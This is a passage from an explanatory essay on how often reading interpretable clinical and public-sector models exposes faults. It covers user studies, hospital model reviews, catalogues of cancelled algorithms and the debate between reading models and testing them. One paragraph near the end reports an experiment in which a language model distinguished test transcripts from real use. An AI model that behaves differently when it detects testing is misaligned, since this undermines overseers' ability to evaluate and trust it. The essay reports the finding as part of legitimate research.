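In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries, or a quarter. The scoring was generous, since the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying that an input needed more testing. They also asked about each affected input, whereas in an ordinary review nobody points to the right curve. Participants did better on two other problems that were nearly stated in the questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve it.

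The published counts combine the two groups, so they do not give a detection rate for the GAM alone. They also do not include false alarms, where readers suspected inputs that were fine.

Some participants saw a fault and accepted it. One GAM user saw that being 38 had the largest effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

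Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the input names in some of the displays, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled displays had less confidence in the model, and among them, those using GAMs were more sceptical than those using Shapley values. But scrambling did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

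GAM users also read the plots more accurately than the others and found them less tiring. But only about 2% of all participants could accurately explain the score on the axis of a single input's plot, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. A reader who can't say what a curve's height means may still see a spike, but will struggle to judge whether it matters.

More experienced participants read the plots better and were less willing to release the model. In a more recent study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that curiosity drove the novices, while the experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. An efficient expert will probably spend less time on harmless curves, but might also skip the curve that shows the fault.

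How often readers find a fault depends a great deal on how obvious it is. In the husky experiment, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after an explanation highlighted it. A figure such as one in four therefore applies only to the people and faults in that study.

### Twelve doctors and eight curves

Doctors may be better than data scientists at spotting a medical mistake because they know things about patients that data scientists do not. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. They trained a GA2M to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using measurements from the first 48 hours. The model had 34 curves and 34 pair terms. Twelve doctors from the hospital's intensive-care department watched a ten-minute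 introduction and then judged eight of these terms. The researchers had chosen four of the eight because they contradicted medical knowledge. The model had learned these faults from patient records without anyone planting them.

The doctors answered yes-or-no questions about each term, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30. They got 83% of the 360 answers right, where guessing would give about 50%, and typically felt certain that they had understood. But they disagreed about which curves contradicted medical knowledge and whether each term should stay in the model.

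This is the question reviewers have to answer in practice, and the researchers had expected low agreement on it because it left so much to judgement.

### Eighty-five terms in four hours

Two years later, some of the same researchers carried out a full review, described in unusual detail in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022). They built an explainable boosting machine to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 stays at the Münster hospital, 5.7% of which were followed by a return or death within that time.

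The researchers began with 1,423 possible inputs, from which a program selected the 80 most useful curves and five pair terms. A senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer then went through all 85 together. They had agreed in advance on four reasons for concern: a term might reproduce a health-care disparity, reflect the way the data was produced, contradict medical knowledge, or be impossible to interpret.

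The review took four hours, or about three minutes per term. The team saw a problem in 33 terms and removed 18. It found no term that reproduced a disparity. The team most often removed a term because nobody could work out what it meant, which was the reason for ten of the 18, including all five pairs. Doctors do not normally consider a patient's age together with how much their blood acidity has varied over three days, so the team could follow the plot without knowing what it implied for treatment.

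Five of the other removals concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. They are the best example in these studies of a natural fault that reading exposed. One curve gave patients a lower risk if their highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team traced this to how the hospital used to run the test for heart-surgery patients. The procedure had changed in 2019, so the pattern would not hold for future patients. Nobody had raised the problem before the review. It probably helped that one reviewer was responsible for the data systems, since a doctor from another hospital could not have known about the change.

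Hegselmann and colleagues report the accuracy of each version of the model as an AUC and as the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the patients the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return or die, and recall is the share of all such patients whom the model flags. Guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which is about 0.06 here.

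| Version of the model | Terms | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Selected curves | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Selected curves and pairs | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the review | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Inspection raised the AUC from 0.646 to 0.680, which the paper calls an improvement, but the model had scored 0.681 before the researchers added the five pairs. Most of the gain probably came from removing those pairs, and a test on held-out patients would have shown that this helped without anyone reading a curve. Removing the other 13 terms seems to have made almost no difference to the AUC. These figures also varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between test periods, so the smaller differences may be noise.

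Because the AUC did not change, the accuracy figures cannot confirm that the reviewers were right to remove those 13 terms. The reviewers may still have been right, since a misleading pattern can raise a score based on past patients, as the asthma example showed.

The table also shows that making the model short enough to read may have hurt its performance. The model with all 1,423 curves did better than any of the readable versions on the precision-recall measure, which the researchers considered more important, but worse than the final model on AUC.

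The number of terms removed is very weak evidence of how many faults the reviewers caught. Suppose ten of the 85 terms were faulty. A team that caught seven of them and wrongly rejected 11 of the 75 good terms would remove 18, as would a team that caught all ten and wrongly rejected eight good terms. Only someone who knew which terms were faulty could distinguish the two teams, and nobody knows that when reviewing a real model.

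### Edits to a sepsis model

*Interpretability, Then What?*, the paper on the GAM Changer editing program, reports a physician's reasons for changing individual curves. The physician, a member of the research team, had trained a GAM on records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. It predicted which children would be treated for sepsis, using seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the notes on why each child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865. The physician edited the curves while sharing a screen with three researchers.

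The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F, where the risk was higher than at 95°F. The physician knew of no reason why a slightly colder child should be safer, and replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had held off treating some of these children to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, which would be another case of treatment confounding. They flattened this dip, then removed several smaller ones at higher temperatures by making the curve rise steadily. The physician said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

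For blood pressure, the predicted risk fell when a reading was more than 15 points below normal for the child's age. The physician raised the risk for these readings, although the lowest were probably measurement errors and only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample were more than 20 points below normal. The risk jumped for extremely high readings, which were probably errors too, but the team left that part of the curve alone. The physician preferred a false alarm about sepsis to a missed case, so doubtful patterns had to be removed only if they lowered the predicted risk. According to the paper, the same team might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

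The team also edited the 2015 pneumonia model with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the rise in risk in patients' late eighties, and changed the curve for patients over 100. The model had rated these oldest patients about as safe as people 30 years younger, so the team gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients. This last edit affected 28 people in the sample of 5,000 and made the model wrong about two more of them, which reduced its accuracy by 0.0004. Women were over-represented among the 28 because they live longer, and the program showed this in its display of correlated inputs.

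In each of these reviews, the team removed or redrew some terms and kept the model. It is unclear whether any of the edited models went into use. The GAM Changer team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there, but the paper reports only the plan. Hegselmann and colleagues report no use of the Münster model in patient care.

The GAM Changer researchers also watched seven data scientists edit a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. All seven used GAMs in their work and had seen patterns in them that made no sense. One curve in the loan model showed applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than those with a little. The task list suggested raising the low-debt end of the curve. Five of the seven said the pattern made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five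 raised it anyway, one because they wanted the relationship to run in a single direction and the other because they did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. Of the other three, one was uncomfortable changing it without asking a finance expert, and one decided to keep it.

People who agreed on the cause of a pattern still disagreed about whether it was a fault. An experiment that counts detected faults needs a right answer about which patterns are faults, and there may not be one for curves like this.

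### Why readers miss faults

The simplest limit on this kind of review is the size of the model. At the Münster team's pace of three minutes per term, reading all 1,423 original curves would have taken about 70 hours. Reading the 4,000-term model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict hospital returns would have taken about 200 hours, or five working weeks for each reviewer. A program can shorten the list, as it did in Münster, but then reviewers see only the terms it kept. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed important confounders and made them impossible to detect. The patient's sex, for example, was available to the program but was not in the final list. This makes the finding that no term reproduced a disparity less reassuring.

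Correlated inputs can hide a fault or make a sound model look faulty. The eight-input model of apartment prices had separate coefficients for bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms. The coefficient for total rooms was negative, which looks absurd but adjusted for the overlap among the three. In the Münster model, several curves often described the same measurement over different periods. The curves could look reasonable separately but not when added together, or the reverse. The reviewers found it hard to judge one measurement in isolation because doctors normally consider many together, along with the patient's history.

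Reviewers can also easily invent reasons for what a model shows. The Münster team noticed that its members tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a term was hard to understand. They kept the age curve even though nobody could explain its peak at 60. The sepsis team may also have invented an explanation without noticing. In its model, predicted risk was lowest at a breathing rate about five breaths a minute below normal. The team found this realistic because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official range suggests. The patients were children, though, and the input already measured the difference from the normal rate for each child's age. The explanation may still be right, but a fact about adults does not establish it.

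The hardest problem is that the curves depend on how the GAM was trained. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several training methods on the same data. In one test, the models predicted which of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. An explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a clear effect of race. A version that at each step updated whichever input reduced the error most had an AUC of 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race.

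The second model was not necessarily fairer than the first. If race is correlated with other inputs, a training method that relies mostly on a few strong inputs can put the effect of race into their curves and leave the curve for race nearly flat. A reader who checked only that curve would approve the model. Deleting a word like "women's" from a recruiting tool can also shift its effect to other inputs, but here the training method caused the shift without anyone deleting an input.

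Chang and colleagues found a similar disagreement in intensive-care records. One input measured how well patients' lungs moved oxygen into the blood. Doctors often had not measured it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Many low-risk patients therefore shared that exact value. The explainable boosting machine showed a sudden drop in risk at 332, which would make an attentive reader suspicious. A GAM made of smooth curves could not represent such a narrow drop, so it spread the distortion over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose measured values fell in that range. The smooth GAM's AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the boosting machine, so the scores gave little sign of the problem.

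A method that shows sudden changes can also show false ones. On the real records, the boosting machine's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to doctors treating patients more aggressively once they pass a round number. But when they made a test dataset with outcomes generated from smooth curves, the boosting machine still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation is plausible for the real data, since doctors do use such thresholds, but a reader cannot tell from the curve alone whether doctors or the training method produced the dip at 175.

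Training a second kind of GAM and comparing the curves would be an easy check. If a strange pattern appears in both, the training method is a less likely cause. If the curves differ, the reviewer at least knows which inputs to investigate in the data. A pattern that appears in both could still be harmful, since every readable model Caruana reports on associated asthma with lower risk.

### Unfamiliar readers and interested reviewers

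The experiments tested Mechanical Turk workers and data scientists rather than doctors, and the data scientists in Kaur's study were mostly unfamiliar with the census data. Participants also had a single session, whereas a developer may work with the same data for months. These are good reasons not to apply the one-in-four figure to a hospital. But lack of expertise cannot explain the apartment result. It takes no expertise to see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, and people corrected the model more once a message drew their attention to the rooms. Doctors who use a model during a busy shift could also miss an odd case because they aren't paying attention to the unusual detail.

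The planted faults also varied in seriousness. Cutting working hours into arbitrary ranges is poor practice, but missing it would rarely hurt anyone. The false ages were more realistic, since somebody made almost the same mistake by filling gaps in the intensive-care records with 332. But natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because nobody knows there is anything to look for. Reviewers can also only recognise a fault that conflicts with something they believe. Doctors would probably have noticed the asthma rule more often than the data scientists noticed the spike at 38, but for years most doctors saw nothing wrong with the race term in the kidney formula.

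The reviews have the opposite weakness. The reviewers were clinicians and the models came from real patient records, but the people who judged the reviews had an interest in the result. The GAM Changer paper demonstrates its authors' own program, and the physicians who made the edits were co-authors. The Münster researchers had built the model under review, though they did not invent the explainable boosting machine, and the model's developer was one of the three reviewers. The researchers still acknowledged that most terms had some problem, that the rule for removing them was vague, and that another team would probably make different choices.

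Developers have also published some of the least flattering evidence. Caruana, who co-wrote the GAM Changer paper, also co-wrote Kaur's study and Chang's comparison. Two other creators of the InterpretML software, Harsha Nori and Samuel Jenkins, also worked on Kaur's study, which found that people trusted the software too much. This makes it hard to argue that the developers hid its weaknesses.

Selective citation is a more realistic concern. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces another type of GAM, considers whether people can interpret such models. It cites Kaur's study for the findings that GAM users answered more accurately, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. In that passage, it leaves out the study's findings that users misplaced their trust and missed faults. Higher confidence is a doubtful advantage when people still miss most of the faults.

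Published reviews are also a poor source of cases in which developers dropped a model after reading it. A team that did so would have little to report in a paper about a new prediction model or an editing program, and might never write one.

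## How often reading a model is what stops it

The public knows about the pneumonia network only because Caruana described it, and about Amazon's tool only because five people talked to a reporter. Nobody knows how many other models people read in those years, or how many they dropped without reporting it publicly.

We can't estimate how often reading a model leads developers to drop it without knowing both how many models they have read and how many they dropped because of what they read. Twenty dropped models would be one in ten if developers had read 200, but one in 5,000 if they had read 100,000. The two famous cases are consistent with either rate, and one or two more would hardly help, because the public hears only about cases that someone chooses to disclose.

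People also mean different things by "how often". Someone who tells the asthma story usually wants to know what share of faulty models a careful reader would catch. Lists of cancelled systems instead show how many of the cancellations happened because someone had read the model.

### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

In 2020 a research group called the Data Justice Lab looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists the 61 systems they found, with 33 in North America, 21 in Europe including Britain, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers acknowledge the list may be incomplete.

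They then recorded the factors that influenced each decision, often several for one system.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Agency's concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
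| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

The entries add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system. The table has no category for faults found by reading a model, but such faults could be counted under effectiveness or bias, so the table alone doesn't show whether there were any. Redden and colleagues also summarise why each system ended. They attribute none of these decisions to someone reading learned rules, weights or curves, so the count is zero.

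Three cases come close to qualifying. Police in the West Midlands of England were testing a program to predict who would commit gun or knife crime. Its developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but the police measured 14–19% for their region, and Wired reported that the program had a coding flaw. Repairs raised the best figure to 25–38%, and the force's ethics committee still rejected further work. Someone may well have found the flaw by reading the code, but it was a programmer's mistake rather than a rule learned from data, and the program still performed badly after the repair.

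The Los Angeles police department's inspector general audited LASER, a crime-prediction programme, and criticised its inconsistent criteria and lack of oversight. The auditors had evidently examined the criteria, but Redden and colleagues do not say that a model had learned them. The third case is a tool that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. Campaigners went to court, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality, and the Home Office dropped it before the judges could review it. The summary does not explain how the campaigners knew what the tool did.

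In at least five of the 61 cases, people had the opposite complaint, that they could not find out how a system reached its results. Los Angeles County tried out a program that used old reports of abuse and neglect to score children's risk of serious harm. Michael Nash, a county official, objected that it was a "black box" that did not show how the variables affected the scores. Massachusetts gave the secrecy of commercial tools as one of six reasons not to use risk scores in bail decisions. Houston teachers won a lawsuit over a rating system that its supplier, SAS, treated as a trade secret.

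These decisions partly resemble Caruana's account of the pneumonia network, which the team rejected because they could not read it. But the obstacle in these cases was largely commercial secrecy, and a company can keep even a very simple formula secret. Nash also reported a 95% false positive rate, which might have ended the Los Angeles project even if the supplier had published every weight.

### What a count of zero can establish

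Suppose that inspection causes a share p of all cancellations, and that the 61 systems are a random sample. The chance of finding no such case is then (1 − p)⁶¹. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/61) ≈ 4.8%

so a true share much above 5% would be hard to reconcile with a count of zero. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 4.9%.

How often reading a model stops it depends heavily on which systems are counted. Sixteen of the 61 entries are public agencies that gave up facial recognition, and others concern payroll, health records or licence plates. Few of these systems had learned weights that an official could have read. By a rough count of the summaries, about 25 of the systems scored people or places, or forecast events. Suppliers kept some of those secret, so the number that a critic or official could have read may be closer to ten.

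| Systems included | Cases of inspection | Upper bound on the true share (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0 | 4.8% |
| All 61, with the three near misses as cases | 3 | 12% |
| The 25 or so with scores or forecasts | 0 | 11% |
| Ten readable systems, if there were ten | 0 | 26% |

All four bounds allow only for chance, which is a smaller problem than how the cases were found. Redden and colleagues could list only cancellations that an expert had heard of or a search engine could find, which favours systems that ended in a public row. Of the 61 cases, public bodies cancelled 31 after putting the systems into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition. Press criticism played a part in 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use.

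If a developer reads a model in its second month and abandons it, there may be no cancelled contract or news report to record the decision. A list of cancellations also leaves out cases where people edited the model instead, as the doctors in Münster and the GAM Changer team did when they disliked a curve.

A list of publicly cancelled models can leave out every model that was dropped because someone read it, as an invented example shows. Public bodies build 1,000 readable models, and 200 of them have a serious fault. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find the fault in 60. They edit 57 of those and drop three before anyone outside hears of them. The other 140 faulty models go into use, and agencies cancel 20 of them after they cause trouble. A researcher who later lists the public cancellations finds only those 20, none of them due to inspection.

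In this example, reading caught 30% of the serious faults. If the reviewers had caught nothing, all 200 faulty models would have gone into use, and the researcher would have found about 29 cancellations, again with none due to inspection. The researcher should therefore expect to find zero cancellations due to inspection whether reading works fairly well or never works.

The summaries may also leave out some causes. Redden and colleagues warn that desk research cannot establish every influence on a decision, and that the effect of press coverage is especially hard to judge. An agency's "concern about bias" could have begun when an analyst noticed a coefficient. The count of zero means only that these public accounts do not mention such a case.

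### Campaigns against 40 algorithms

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues later studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, 24 of which organisations had abandoned (*The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024). The researchers went through three databases of AI incidents up to the end of 2023, consulted academics and campaigners, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough documentation, and stopped adding more when they found no new themes.

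That is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but it can't produce a rate. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision made because of harm or potential harm, so a system that an agency dropped only because it cost too much would not qualify. At least seven of their cases are also on Redden's list, including Houston's teacher ratings and Pittsburgh's predictive policing, so adding the two totals would count some systems twice.

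Johnson and colleagues sort the critics' investigations into two groups, neither of which covers reading the model itself. In the first, critics audited an algorithm's outputs. In the second, they looked into the human decisions around it, such as whether a city had consulted the people its police would watch.

One reason that reading a model has seldom been what stopped it is that critics seldom had access to the model. Jordan's government would not disclose the 57 indicators that an algorithm used to decide which poor families received cash. Spain's interior ministry refused requests to audit a program that assessed the danger to victims of domestic violence, so a non-profit organisation interviewed women the program had assessed. Outsiders mostly examine outputs because they have access to nothing else. Their success with output audits does not show that an insider with the weights would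 have learned less.

Three of the 40 cases come closer to being stopped by inspection than any on Redden's list. One is Amazon's recruiting tool, which Johnson and colleagues, like most accounts, say was dropped because of gender bias. Another is a Missouri formula for deciding who qualified for care at home, which the state published for comment before using it. Outside researchers found that it would cut care for many people and contained logical errors. Someone probably found the errors by reading the rules, but the coalition opposing the formula estimated the cuts by testing its outputs on assessments that nurses filled out for 1,200 patients.

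The third is an Idaho formula that set care budgets for people with disabilities. A class action forced the state to make the formula public, and the court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional. Idaho is probably the best example in either catalogue of disclosure helping to end a system. But the case was slow, and the lawyers spent 2,000 hours on it and paid experts more than $40,000. The state also gave up the formula because it lost the lawsuit, not because officials read the formula and changed their minds, as the scientists do in the asthma story.

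Between none and three of the 40 cases involve inspection, depending on how strictly one counts. Relatively few owners published their reasons for abandoning their systems. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had motives they did not mention, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

Neither catalogue includes St George's, where the written rules helped to prove discrimination in the 1980s. Redden and colleagues stopped collecting in September 2020, and Johnson and colleagues reviewed only incidents posted before 2024, so neither covers the last three years.

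### What developers say they do

Researchers can also ask developers directly, which is the only practical way to learn about faults that nobody published. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation methods. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used these methods, or had advised companies that used them.

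Organisations used explanations mostly for their own engineers and data scientists, who wanted to check a model before deployment. Few showed explanations to the people affected by the model's decisions. Engineers were the audience for five of the eight uses listed in a table. They compared the inputs that seemed to drive a prediction with what they or an expert expected, and investigated when the two disagreed. Bhatt and colleagues attribute some of these disagreements to spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis.

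Such a check might turn up a fault like the asthma rule, so the interviews support the idea that developers find faults they never publish. However, Bhatt and colleagues do not count the faults that engineers found or the models they dropped. The study also concentrates on post-hoc explanations of single predictions, and none of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole. An engineer who checks why a model scored one patient as low-risk may never see the curve that applies to all patients.

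Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so they probably took more care than average. Even so, one research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues add that organisations sometimes produced them only to meet a requirement.

The data scientists who did not use explanations mostly wanted them for practical jobs, such as finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 input variables and thought five might work as well. Someone who reads a model to shorten it could find a fault by accident, but may also delete a strange variable without asking why it was strange.

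Newer surveys also don't show how often reading a model leads developers to drop it. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for firmer foundations in research on explanations, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 34 used post-hoc explanations, including nine who also used readable models. Another nine used only readable models. In total, 18 of the 43 worked with models they could read, a much larger share than talk of black boxes might suggest, though a survey this small may not represent the field.

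The paper's main results exclude the nine respondents who used only readable models, because most of the questions concerned post-hoc methods. That makes sense for the paper's purpose, but those nine were among the respondents best able to say how often reading a model exposes a fault.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people in industry and academia about why they wanted explanations of language software, what made an explanation good and which methods they used. The answers describe habits. To estimate how often reading a model leads developers to drop it, an interviewer would have to ask how many models each person had read in the past year and what happened to each one.

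The closest evidence on how often reading a model leads developers to drop it comes from the GAM Changer study. All seven data scientists in the study had seen patterns that made no sense in their own models, so such patterns may be common wherever people use readable models. But the researchers had sought out people who used these models, and seeing an odd pattern doesn't mean that a developer will drop the model because of it.

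### Whether to rely on reading or testing

Caruana concludes from his experience that most data contains unexpected "land mines", so experts need models they can understand and repair. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build readable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. If they are right, developers with readable models routinely find and fix faults like the asthma rule, and that case is unusual mainly because someone reported it.

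Others put more weight on testing. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that doctors have long used treatments without anyone fully understanding why they work. He thinks showing that a system is accurate and reliable matters more than explaining it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, doubts that current explanation methods can tell a doctor whether to trust a particular prediction, and favours thorough validation. Her criticism mainly concerns post-hoc explanations, so it conflicts less with Caruana's position than it may seem.

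Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, turn the case for testing into a formal rule. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that tests miss, but deny that it should decide whether anyone may use the model. Their comparison is with surgeons, whom hospitals authorise on the basis of exams, supervised practice and results, without a theory of how surgeons think. For each proposed use d of a model, a reviewer would give a mark of 0 or 1 on six points:

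- whether real use stays within the approved purpose
- whether someone can check the outputs
- whether anyone monitors results after release
- whether a named party is responsible
- whether the people affected can appeal
- whether there is a procedure for withdrawing the model

The overall mark is the lowest of the six:

VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Readability is not one of the six points, so a readable model with no monitoring plan scores 0, and an opaque model can score 1. A reviewer can still use evidence from inside a model to support the six points.

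Konrad and colleagues say that nobody needs to look inside a model when someone can check its outputs independently. That check is hard to do for hospital admissions, because the misleading asthma rule improves a model's score on the old pneumonia records. Reading the rule is an easy way to notice a possible problem before a hospital sends anyone home. A trial would be a better test than reading the rule or using old records, but an ethics committee would want to know about the asthma rule before approving one.

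Supporters of reading models can point to a few well-described cases in which it exposed a fault. The best is the blood-clotting curve in Münster, because a test on patients from before the hospital changed its procedure would have missed the problem. But none of these accounts includes the number of other reviews that found nothing. In the experiments, readers missed most of the planted faults, which is also evidence against the claim that reading routinely catches them.

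Supporters of testing can point to cases in the catalogues. A Swedish review found that 10–15% of an automated benefits system's decisions were wrong, and the government switched the system off. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped its burglary forecasts after a four-year trial and an outside evaluation. Epic, an American company that sells hospital-record software, had supplied several hundred hospitals with a linear model for predicting sepsis. Epic could presumably have read every weight, but outside researchers found the model's weaknesses by testing it. Its AUC was lower than reported, and it raised many false alarms. Epic then replaced it with a model that used different inputs and predicted a different outcome.

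These tests often came late. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud reportedly accused 40,000 people falsely within two years, and the state kept using it while evidence of the errors accumulated. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review of documents for medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9% of the documents contained a study designed to track the device's performance after release. The argument that hospitals should rely on monitoring models instead of reading them is weaker if most hospitals do neither.

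Some newer systems are also harder to test because they can recognise when they are being tested. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that Google released in 2025, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A sepsis score with a few dozen inputs cannot change its behaviour because it is being tested, so this problem has little bearing on the models in most of the famous cases.

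### Records that would give a rate

Organisations could settle much of the dispute by keeping a log of every model they review. For each fault, they would note whether reading, testing or a complaint had revealed it, and whether they halted, edited or replaced the model. The log would need to include reviews that found nothing, because otherwise they couldn't calculate how often reading a model leads them to halt it.

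Banks probably hold the best existing records. Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that their internal risk and legal teams must review every model before use. Under the American guidance they follow, SR 11-7, they are expected to check that the model makes sense, keep monitoring it, and compare its predictions with outcomes. Banks are therefore supposed to do what both sides recommend, and their files could show which step led them to more faults. But the files are confidential, and a model for loan defaults may have different faults from one for pneumonia.

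Redden and colleagues recommend open registers of the systems public bodies use. Supporters of such registers want them to include audit results and each system's variables. If agencies also published what changed between versions, outsiders could count edits as well as cancellations.

The log would need to be large if halts are rare. If reading stops one model in 100, the log needs about 300 reviews for a 95% chance of including at least one halt. If reading stops one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. Edits seem to be much more common, so a few dozen complete reviews might be enough for a rough estimate of how often reading changes a model.

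A smaller study could estimate how many faults both methods miss. One team reads a set of models and another only tests them, without comparing notes. Suppose that the readers find 12 faults and the testers find 20, with six faults on both lists. The readers have then found 6 of the testers' 20, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the faults, the total is

12 × 20 / 6 = 40

Together, the two teams have found 26 different faults, which leaves about 14 that neither noticed. This estimate is too low if some faults are so obvious that both teams are likely to find them, and it doesn't measure how much harm the missed faults would do.

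To find out whether reading a model prevents harm, researchers could give half of a large group of project teams both the learned curves and the usual test results before launch, and the other half only the test results. They would then follow the models in use. For projects that ended years ago, the best remaining source is the people who made the decision, and Johnson and colleagues suggest interviewing them.
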